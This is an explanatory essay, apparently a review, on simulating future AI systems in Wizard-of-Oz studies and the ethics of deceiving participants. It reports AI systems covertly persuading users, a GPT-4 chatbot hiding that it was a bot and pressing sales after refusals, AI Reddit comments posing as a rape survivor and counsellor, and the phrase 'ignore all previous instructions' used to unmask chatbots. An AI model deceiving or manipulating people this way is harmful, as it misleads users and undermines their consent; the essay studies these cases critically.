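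Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many covert arguments were weeks old by then. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. These people may have differed from the others in other ways, so this is only a hint. But persuasion clearly fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

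Together, the two studies suggest that hiding an attempt to persuade takes away much of what makes AI persuasive. An AI that can make 37 claims in a conversation gains little from that ability if it can only slip in two sentences while helping with a household budget. It can't just push harder, because people notice. Even with this restraint, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

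A more capable AI might still do better. The chatbot followed a fixed instruction to mention the policy briefly. A future system might plan over many conversations, or influence people through its choice of sources without naming the policy. Velez and colleagues also studied only one issue and warned participants that they might see persuasive material.

These findings are partly good news for researchers using hidden operators. A person can write two persuasive sentences about basic income about as well as a chatbot can, so the operator's lack of superhuman skill matters less for covert persuasion. The obstacle is the amount of work, since the covert group's 92,308 conversations would have taken human operators more than 15,000 hours at ten minutes each. The results also show a weakness in short experiments. These guarantee that the persuasive conversation takes place, so they measure what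 happens once an AI has somebody's attention, but not how often it will get that attention.

### Giving the operator an advantage

Researchers can give an operator an advantage in one area, but they can't make the operator more capable in every way. The simplest method is to supply the answers, as Nasir's team did for Connect 4, but the operator then has the answers without the reasoning behind them. If a participant asks why a move is good, the operator has to make up an explanation, and the participant may reject excellent advice because the operator explained it badly. Researchers can prepare explanations too, but only for questions they expect.

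An operator who has private information about a participant can seem to know them unusually well. Velez's team asked people who already used AI to bring a document from their usual chatbot describing their preferences, so that the new chatbot could pick up where the old one had left off. A hidden operator could read such a document before the session and seem to remember months of conversation. This would be a reasonable way to study how people react when a machine seems to know them. But the operator could not imitate an AI that could infer things from the document that no human reader would notice.

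Extra time lets an operator check facts and improve an argument. But taking that time during the session makes the machine slower, and Hackenburg's results suggest that much of a persuasive AI's advantage over people comes from speed and volume. The Manitoba researchers explained their robot's pauses as "thinking time", which is plausible for a machine solving a hard problem but less so for one making small talk. Preparing beforehand avoids the delay, but the operator then has to guess what participants will say.

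Researchers can also recruit experts. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), two physician assistants secretly controlled a robotic medical cart that helped healthcare workers find supplies during a simulated emergency. Their medical knowledge let them demonstrate what the researchers called "ideal" robot behaviour. In some sessions of *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, a second researcher with experience in mechanical engineering sat with the operator and gave advice. A team can cover more subjects than any one person and can divide the work of listening, searching and writing. But its members have to confer, which takes time, and the team may know no more about any one question than its most knowledgeable member.

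The operator could instead get help from a current AI, for example by choosing the best of ten drafts. The simulated AI might then perform better than the current AI alone, because the operator can catch mistakes. It might also perform worse, if the operator picks drafts they like rather than the ones that work on participants. Most of the ability still comes from the current AI, so the method can't simulate one that is much more capable.

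Another option is to put the participant at a disadvantage. The drone experiments did this by showing photographs so briefly that a machine could plausibly have seen more. However, how people respond when they know they barely saw something is weak evidence of how an experienced radiographer would respond to an AI that disagrees with them after they have studied a scan for ten minutes.

Each of these methods works best for studying the one advantage it provides. An operator with perfect medical answers can help show whether nurses follow correct but surprising advice, but not how they would respond to a machine that was also faster, more persuasive and familiar with every patient, because those abilities might reinforce one another.

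### Letting a language model play the part

A language-model operator avoids a human operator's limits on typing speed and stamina, but it can go wrong in ways that a trained person would not. Fang and colleagues therefore proposed testing it on other models before using it with people. They had GPT-4 play a persuasive chatbot and another copy of GPT-4 play the participant, and generated 131 conversations of 25 messages each. Most were about electric cars, greener household appliances or giving to charity.

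Software then checked the messages for abuse, repetition and readability. The operator was polite regardless of the simulated participant's age, ethnicity or politics. But it repeated itself more as the conversation went on. The similarity between its successive messages rose from 0.53 in the first part of the conversation to 0.66 in the last, on a scale where 1 means that two messages have the same meaning. Its messages also became harder to read. Making its wording more random reduced the repetition, but at the highest setting many messages were barely readable. In one conversation the operator began talking as if it were the participant.

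The researchers chose the settings that had worked best and had the model talk to 56 people about buying an electric car. It introduced itself as Jamie and hid that it was a bot. People rated the conversation highly, and Jamie repeated itself less with them than when it talked to another model. But two experts who read a sample of the conversations noticed that it politely kept selling after people had made their reluctance clear. It also assumed that they could charge a car at home overnight, and showed little sympathy when they said they couldn't afford one.

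The trial run with simulated participants helped rule out abuse and find workable settings, but it did not reveal the pushiness, perhaps because a model playing a customer resists differently from a person who can't afford a car. Pushiness would be a serious problem in a study of manipulation. If the operator applies pressure when it should only give reasons, the researchers may credit the reasons with an effect that came from the pressure. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones will have different faults, which is a reason to repeat both stages with each new model.

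Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023), in *Scarecrows in Oz*, suggest using language models for parts of a robot that are not being studied. They call such a part a Scarecrow, after the character in Baum's novel who has no brain. For example, a researcher studying a robot's moral reasoning could use a language model to convert spoken orders into input for the reasoning software. Several Scarecrows can work at once, where a team of hidden people would be impractical. The paper warns that language models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, reproduce prejudices and change from one version to the next, so it asks researchers to report the exact model, version and instructions they used.

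Small models may make such studies easier to repeat. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* describes a study of nearly 77,000 British participants in which extra training could make very small, widely available models as persuasive as huge commercial ones. A laboratory could keep its own copy of such a model and use the same operator five years later, which is impossible with a person and difficult with a commercial chatbot. The finding also shows that an AI doesn't have to be more capable in general to be more persuasive.

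Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, propose using AI agents as confederates in experiments. Researchers could give an agent a warm or a cold personality, or present it as a person or a machine, and still let participants talk to it freely. This combines some of the control of a scripted operator with the flexibility of an improvising one. The control is imperfect, however, because a small change in the instructions can alter what a model does.

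AI agents may also be poor substitutes for people. In one experiment, human traders pushed the price of an asset to about three times its real value before it crashed, while AI traders mostly kept it close to that value. An agent playing a human trader would therefore mislead participants about how people behave. An agent playing an AI trader would avoid this problem, but it would represent today's AI traders, and future ones might behave differently.

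### Simulating a future system or testing a current one

Once a language model writes the replies, a study may no longer simulate anything. If a company could release the same chatbot tomorrow, the researchers have tested a current system, whatever they told participants about it. Velez and colleagues did this deliberately by adding one paragraph to the instructions of existing chatbots. Their results are better evidence about present-day AI than any hidden operator could provide, but they may not apply to later systems.

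By contrast, Fang and colleagues wanted their operator to draw out people's reactions to a specialised chatbot that nobody had built, and did not intend the operator to become that chatbot. This approach makes sense if the missing system would differ mainly in its role or knowledge. It is less convincing if the system would mainly be better at persuading, because a pushy GPT-4 can't show how people would react to a system that had learned when to stop pushing.

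Williams and colleagues ask researchers to state whether a language model is a temporary stand-in or part of the intended product, and what would have to replace it. By 2026 this distinction had become harder to maintain. Robots seldom have hidden operators once they leave the laboratory, but *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers typically use language models, or expect to use them, on robots that will leave it.

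A study still simulates a future system if the researchers add something that the current model lacks and participants respond to that addition. For example, researchers could secretly give a language model the correct diagnoses of the patients it advises doctors about. Its accuracy would be simulated, but its tone, speed and explanations would be those of the current model. The study could then help forecast how doctors will respond to nearly perfect accuracy, provided that later systems explain themselves in a broadly similar way. To check whether this condition matters, the researchers could run the study with two quite different models. If doctors follow one far more often than the other, accuracy alone will not predict what they do.

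Researchers can also weaken a current system and measure how people's responses change as its abilities are restored. Hackenburg's restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation, while the unrestricted one made 37 and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Going from 12 to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling corresponded to roughly 2.6 points. If the trend continued, an AI that made 74 claims would be another 2.6 points more persuasive.

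The trend might not continue. The unrestricted AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, and twice as many in 14 minutes would be about 270 words a minute, which would leave most people no time to think or reply. Participants' reading speed could therefore limit this kind of persuasion before the AI's ability did. A trend also can't predict a new ability, such as working out which single argument would change a particular person's mind.

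### A cover story for people who use chatbots

Everyday experience with chatbots has changed what participants take as signs of a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), 284 people took part in five-minute text conversations. A judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who used slang, judges chose it 73 percent of the time, mistaking the real person for the machine. Without that character, they chose it only 36 percent of the time.

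The 73 percent is no guide to how many participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study would believe the cover story, even though it seems to suggest that people easily mistake a person for a machine. The judges knew that exactly one partner was a machine and that it was imitating a person. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants have only the operator to judge, and the researchers tell them at the start that the operator is an AI.

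An unaided operator's limited ability also makes them easier to discover, because they are slow, make typing mistakes and don't know everything. Some judges took a typing mistake as a sign of a person, and others took ignorance as one. Many of Fang's participants recognised Jamie as a bot because it typed too fast. When Hackenburg's team made their AI slower and briefer, people rated it as more human. Kelley could reply slowly and make the odd spelling mistake without being discovered because his participants had little idea how a computer would talk. Participants today can compare the operator with the fast, knowledgeable chatbot on their phones.

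A cover story for a more capable AI therefore has to explain why the AI is slower than those people already know. The researchers could say that it checks every answer before replying, but this also suggests that its answers are good. That may make people defer to it more, so the researchers should tell the comparison group the same thing.

Operators also need to prepare for participants who test them. The most accurate judges in the Turing test said something bizarre to see how their partners would react, or used tricks that make chatbots misbehave, such as telling them to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did this, but an operator who responds with obvious amusement could reveal that they are human. Recruiting people who rarely use chatbots may not help. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between how often people used chatbots and how well they identified the human, although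 they had not planned this analysis.

*Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* proposes a way to measure whether a hidden operator passes as an AI. Researchers tell participants that they will deal with a person in one session and an AI in another, without saying which comes first, and the same operator secretly plays both. After each session, participants rate how autonomous their partner seemed. If the operator plays the AI convincingly, participants should give clearly higher ratings in that session than in the one where the operator acts naturally. Telling participants that one partner is human will make them look for signs of a person, so the method suits a pilot study better than the main experiment.

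## The ethics of deceiving participants

When a hidden person runs a supposed AI, participants don't know that somebody is listening to them or who is responsible for the machine's output. Researchers often also mislead them about the purpose of the study. In the Manitoba obedience experiment, for example, participants thought they were helping engineers test a robot.

Researchers who mislead participants about a study's purpose can usually correct this afterwards without much harm. Hiding who is responsible for the machine's words is more serious. If a supposed AI tells a participant to stop taking a medicine, a hidden operator chose that advice or allowed it, and the participant cannot ask about the operator's qualifications.

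Hiding the human operator matters most when people confide in the machine, because what they reveal depends partly on who they think will hear it. Some of Ho's participants described their feelings to what they thought was a chatbot, but a person read everything they wrote. If someone mentions an affair because they think they are talking to a program, they have told a stranger, and debriefing them cannot undo that.

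Kelley avoided this problem by telling participants that he was watching the printout. They were wrong about who was interpreting their messages, but they knew that a person could see their appointments.

### Whether the deception is worth it

Researchers have a good reason to deceive people when they are studying belief. If they tell participants that somebody is listening, they cannot find out how candid people are with a machine that seems private. *Deception by researchers is necessary and not necessarily evil* (2001) argues that researchers can be completely open when they ask questions with correct answers, but often need deception to study personal secrets, because people otherwise try to look good.

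This case is stronger when a study can reveal dangers before a product is released. If companies are going to sell AI counsellors to millions of people, it may be better to mislead a few hundred volunteers for an hour than to discover the dangers after customers have started confiding in them. Researchers can also explain the deception to the volunteers afterwards and offer them support, which the customers of a bad product may not get.

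The main objection to hiding the operator is that people cannot properly consent without knowing a fact that would have changed their decision. It is strongest in the studies that most need deception. If people reveal more when they think no person is listening, many of them care whether a person is listening. Researchers who use this effect to justify a study therefore can't treat the hidden listener as a detail that participants didn't need to know.

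Participants are certain to be deceived, but the benefit claimed in the argument from foresight depends on the result holding for later AI and on somebody acting on it. Too small a sample is an ethical problem as well as a statistical one, because an experiment with two groups of ten deceives twenty people and will probably not answer its question.

Deception can also leave people with false beliefs about technology. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) notes that participants who don't understand what a robot can do may expect too much of later robots and lose trust when those robots disappoint them. Similarly, if someone gets excellent medical advice from an "AI" and never learns that a doctor wrote it, they might rely too much on the next chatbot they use. The paper found no standard practice for handling the ethics of hidden operators.

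### Why economists refuse to deceive

Psychologists deceive participants fairly often, and estimates of the share of psychology studies that use deception have rarely fallen much below 20 percent. Experimental economists hardly ever deceive participants. According to *Experimental Economics’ Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (2015), economics journals almost never publish experiments that use explicit deception, and funders almost never pay for them.

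Economists object to deception mostly for practical reasons. They often pay participants based on what they decide in the experiment, and if participants suspect that the stated payments are false, researchers can learn little about how people respond to those payments. Laboratories also depend on the same public trust, so one team's deception could ruin another team's experiment.

In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed the psychological evidence on the effects of deception. They concluded that people who have experienced deception become suspicious, and that this probably affects the judgements of a non-negligible number of them. But they found little evidence that deception damages the reputation of research among people who have not experienced it. They advised economists to keep their ban on deception. In *Deception in Experiments*, Hertwig and Ortmann returned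 to the concern that participants try to guess the experimenter's real intentions and change their behaviour, which would undermine the control that deception is meant to provide.

Suspicion among people who have already been deceived in a study is a serious problem for Wizard-of-Oz research, because universities often recruit from the same pool of students. Suppose that one study in five uses deception and a student takes part in five studies a year. The student then has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being deceived at least once that year. Someone who has learned about one hidden operator will presumably look for another. None of the participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reported having been in a conformity or deception experiment before. This helps that study, but it leaves fewer people without such experience for later studies.

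The lack of wider damage is more reassuring, but the review is from 2002. Members of today's online survey panels can warn thousands of others about a study within minutes.

Economists usually object to false statements but not to leaving something out. By that standard, a researcher may not tell participants that a robot with a hidden operator is autonomous, but may ask them to talk to it and let them assume that it is. *Experimental Economics’ Inconsistent Ban on Deception* argues that this standard is inconsistent, because participants who discover a misleading omission may also distrust the next experimenter.

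The distinction between withholding information and lying is especially hard to defend when researchers actively hide the information. In *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior*, the operator hid the remote control and pretended to be busy. A person can create a false belief this way without saying anything false, and the participant is no better informed than if the operator had lied.

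### The current rules

Under standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

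Psychologists must also explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. They must then let participants withdraw their data. Waiting until data collection ends stops early participants from telling later ones about the operator, but it could leave someone believing for months that they had confided only in a machine.

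The APA is revising its code. The December 2024 draft of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) would still allow deception only if other methods could not achieve the value of the research, but it drops the explicit requirement that significant value justify the deception. Read literally, the draft might permit a fairly trivial study if deception were the only way to run it. The draft is not in force, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, part of the programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, lists a session on the continuing revision.

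The code applies to psychologists, but many people who run hidden-operator studies are engineers or computer scientists. In the United States, their work may come under the Common Rule, the federal regulations for research on people that the government conducts or supports. An AI company that pays for its own experiments may therefore fall outside both.

One exemption from the Common Rule's usual requirements covers brief, harmless and painless behavioural experiments with adults who agree to take part, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. To use it, researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find the experiment offensive or embarrassing, and must meet conditions on privacy. If the research involves deceiving participants about its nature or purposes, researchers must first tell them that they will be unaware of these or misled about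 them, and get their agreement to take part on those terms.

A deceptive study that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still go ahead with the approval of an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people. The board can alter or waive the consent requirements if four main conditions hold:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
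- The researchers could not practicably carry it out with ordinary consent.
- The change will not harm participants' rights and welfare.
- The researchers will give participants further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

If the board only alters the consent procedure, it can let researchers leave out particular items, such as the purpose of the study, but it can't remove the general duty to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. A reasonable person who was going to discuss secrets would probably want to know about a hidden listener, so the board would have to waive the consent requirement rather than just alter it.

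### A supposed AI counsellor

Suppose researchers want to know whether students will confide in an AI counsellor that is better than any that exists. Sixty adult students each spend 40 minutes typing about something that worries them. The researchers tell them that an AI will reply and that no person will see the conversation while it is going on. In fact, a trained counsellor in the next room writes every reply.

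Standard 8.07 first requires the researchers to explain why they can't use a language model. In 2014 they could have said that no program was good enough. A current model can hold this kind of conversation, so they now need to explain what the human counsellor adds.

Researchers also have to show that the study has significant value. If they expect an effect as large as the one on fear of judgement in the SimSensei experiment, about 0.39 standard deviations, comparing two groups of 30 gives them roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting it, which makes it hard to justify deceiving 60 people.

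Whether the study could cause severe distress depends on what the students talk about. A student may be mildly embarrassed to learn that a stranger has read about their exam worries, but it could be much worse if the stranger has read their account of sexual abuse. The researchers can suggest a topic and screen people beforehand, but they can't fully control what comes up. They also need a plan for what the counsellor does if someone mentions suicide, even if following the plan would reveal the deception.

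The participants could withdraw their data afterwards, as the standard requires. This would delete the transcript, but the counsellor would still have read it.

The Common Rule's exemption would probably not apply, even if the students agreed beforehand to be deceived. A federal advisory committee considered a similar case in guidance published by the US health department (HHS, 2017). In that case, students use a simulated dating app, and a member of the research team poses as a possible date and rejects each of them. The researchers tell the students in advance that some of the study's goals and methods are being withheld. The committee concluded that the study would not qualify for the exemption because many students would feel ashamed, embarrassed or humiliated, both when they were rejected and when the researchers later explained the deception.

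Students could feel the same when they learn who was operating the AI counsellor. The study would be much more likely to qualify if they had discussed only how to organise their week. The committee accepted an experiment in which restaurant customers agreed to be deceived but did not know that researchers were varying the restaurant's tipping policy.

The researchers could improve the original study by telling students that trained members of the team can read the conversation as it happens. The students would then know the fact most likely to affect what they reveal, though not who was writing the replies. Some would be less candid. But staff at AI companies may be able to read conversations too, so a study that promises complete privacy may predict less accurately how people will use a commercial AI counsellor.

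### Whether the operator has to be secret

Researchers often assume that participants would behave differently if they knew about the operator. Nasir and colleagues ran their Connect 4 experiment because they could find no study that had tested this by revealing the operator early. In the first game, the robot gave the best advice. In the second it gave second-best advice, which guaranteed that participants would lose, and in the third it went back to giving the best advice. Participants rated the robot's likeability and intelligence, and their trust in it. These ratings did not differ significantly according to whether the robot had said it had an operator, said it was autonomous or said nothing about this.

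Nasir's team suggests that some studies may not need to hide the operator. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the groups were very small and behaved differently in some ways. Few of the people who heard from the robot that it had an operator believed it, so the experiment cannot show how people behave once they know about an operator.

It does show that people can be told something without understanding or believing it. When a robot announces that a human is controlling it, participants may take this as a joke or a scripted line. Researchers who want informed consent should introduce the operator or show participants the controls, and then check that they have understood.

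In a larger test, *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a small humanoid robot whose operator was either hidden or in the open. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less like a person, but they felt about as close to it and trusted it about as much. If the two groups were equal in size, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. Each child met the robot only once. Still, researchers studying children's closeness to robots or trust in them now need a better reason for secrecy than the assumption that openness would ruin the experiment.

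Children need more protection than adults because they are less able to judge what they are agreeing to, and the Common Rule's exemption for deception does not cover them. Researchers can at least tell the parents everything beforehand. This does little harm to the study's validity if the parents keep the secret until the session is over.

Debriefing a child can be difficult. Most of the children who watched an adult put Robovie in a closet thought it had feelings. They might feel foolish or disappointed to learn that a person had been speaking for it, but without that explanation they might go on believing that an adult had mistreated a frightened friend. Nasir's team cites a study in which children rated a robot as less intelligent after learning that a person operated it, so children seem to take in the explanation. Letting them try the controls would probably make the explanation clearer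 and less upsetting.

### People who learn that they obeyed

Someone who gave what they thought were electric shocks on a robot's orders learns at the debriefing that nobody was hurt, but also that they were willing to hurt somebody. Kimmel (2011), in *Deception in psychological research*, writes that the public was most disturbed by what Milgram's experiments revealed about people in general. Participants learn this about themselves without having asked to. Psychologists call this inflicted insight, and researchers can't undo it by correcting the cover story.

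In a follow-up survey, most of Milgram's participants said they were glad to have taken part. This is some evidence against lasting harm, but people who have had an unpleasant experience have a reason to decide it was worthwhile. The approval of most participants also doesn't help the few who remain upset.

Researchers can warn people beforehand that the machine may ask them to do things they would rather not, and that they can refuse. This is fairer, but it also makes refusal easier and so lowers the obedience the researchers are trying to measure. If the study only works when people feel they can't refuse, that is a reason to doubt whether it should go ahead.

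Researchers should begin the debriefing by asking participants what they thought was happening. Participants can then describe any real doubts before they learn the truth. Once they know it, they have more reason to invent doubts as an excuse. Researchers can also truthfully tell them that many others obeyed, as about 90 percent did in the Polish experiment with shocks. They should check on participants later, because some may start to worry only after getting home.

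### The people behind the machine

Rea, Geiskkovitch and Young (2017), in *Wizard of Awwws*, noticed in their own robot experiments that hidden operators could also find it distressing to antagonise, deceive or argue with participants. Ethics reviews generally consider the risk to participants but not to researchers. Rea's team used psychological theory to assess how stressful recent robot studies might have been for the people running them, and recommended ways to reduce that stress.

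The team assessed the potential for stress in published designs, so this is good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common or severe it is. It should still be taken seriously. An operator who runs 40 sessions of an obedience experiment has 40 unpleasant arguments, while each participant has only one. The person playing the AI counsellor would read about 60 people's troubles and deceive all of them. Operators may also be students whose supervisor designed the study, which makes it hard for them to refuse.

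Prepared lines might help, since pressing a button is probably less upsetting than thinking of a new way to insist. Several operators could share the sessions, and any operator should be able to stop a session. A language-model operator would spare people most of this work, although somebody might still have to monitor the conversations.

### When people never agreed to take part

In 2025, it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly used AI to argue with people on Reddit. Over several months, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The comments came from accounts that seemed to belong to people. On some accounts, the AI claimed personal experience it could not have had, posing as a rape survivor on one and a trauma counsellor on another. For some replies, the researchers used software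 to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from earlier posts.

In the Reddit study, the machine posed as people, which reverses the usual deception in a Wizard-of-Oz study. More importantly, the forum's users had not agreed to take part in any research. Laboratory participants may be wrong about who is speaking, but they know they are in an experiment and can leave. The Reddit users could not refuse or stop, and they learned of the experiment when the moderators told them. The forum's rules also prohibited undisclosed AI comments. After public criticism, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

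The best defence of such an experiment is that people may respond differently to persuasion when they know researchers are studying them. Losing that realism is a real drawback, but researchers have since studied the same question with consent. Hackenburg's participants agreed to take part in research, although nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Velez's team covertly tried to change people's political views after warning them that they might see persuasive material. These studies make it difficult to argue that the Zurich team had no alternative.

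Some robot experiments resemble the Zurich case more than ordinary laboratory work. The students who met Booth's cookie robot at their dormitory door had not agreed to take part in research either. The robot approached them in public for about a minute and did not ask about their private lives, so the likely harm was smaller. But it tried to get past the lock that protected their homes, and the residents had no say in this.

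### Designs that deceive less

Researchers can ask people to agree in advance to possible deception, as the Common Rule's exemption requires. The consent form might state that the team will withhold or misrepresent some facts about the study until the end. Participants then know that they may be deceived, but they don't know the particular fact that might have mattered to them. The dating-app example shows why this agreement alone is not enough.

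Advance consent may make people more suspicious. Researchers can measure this in a pilot study by warning half of the participants and comparing suspicion rates. If the warning raised the rate from 10 to 20 percent, they would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They could also get consent weeks earlier, when people join a pool for several studies, so that the warning is less fresh in their minds.

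The warning may also change who takes part, since people who refuse to let researchers deceive them may well be more wary of machines too. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people decline, and that 52 of the remaining 80 follow the machine's advice. The measured rate of deference would be 65 percent. If only 6 of the 20 who declined would have followed the advice, the true rate for all 100 would be 58 percent.

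With partial disclosure, researchers reveal the facts most likely to affect people's willingness to take part and conceal the rest. They might explain that staff can read messages, or that a person may step in when the system has trouble. This would probably have little effect on the results when participants are asking for directions, but more in a study of confessions, since the SimSensei participants who thought a person was in control were more afraid of judgement. Researchers could give every group the same notice, which would keep comparisons between versions of the machine fair even if everyone became more guarded.

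Letting people withdraw their data after the debriefing gives them some control over how researchers use what they did or said. It can also distort the results, because the most embarrassed people may be the ones who withdraw. If 60 out of 100 people obeyed a robot and 10 of those 60 withdrew, the measured rate would fall from 60 percent to 56 percent (50 out of 90). Researchers have to accept this distortion, but they can report how many people withdrew from each group so readers can judge how far off the published figure might be.

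Participants need a debriefing that explains the deception before they can decide whether to withdraw their data. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* calls appropriate debriefing vital, and at least one of the researchers interviewed for it named deception as an ethical problem. In online studies, participants can miss the debriefing by closing the browser. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* found little sign that web studies using deception had safeguards against this. Researchers could send the debriefing through the recruitment service to everyone who started the study, and wait to use each person's data until that person has had time to respond.

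Open role play removes the need for most of these safeguards, but it cannot replace deception in a study of whether people trust what they believe is a machine. For many such studies, researchers can now use a working system and tell participants truthfully that it is an AI, so nobody unknowingly confides in a person. Researchers may still have to conceal the study's purpose, and they cannot study abilities that the system lacks.
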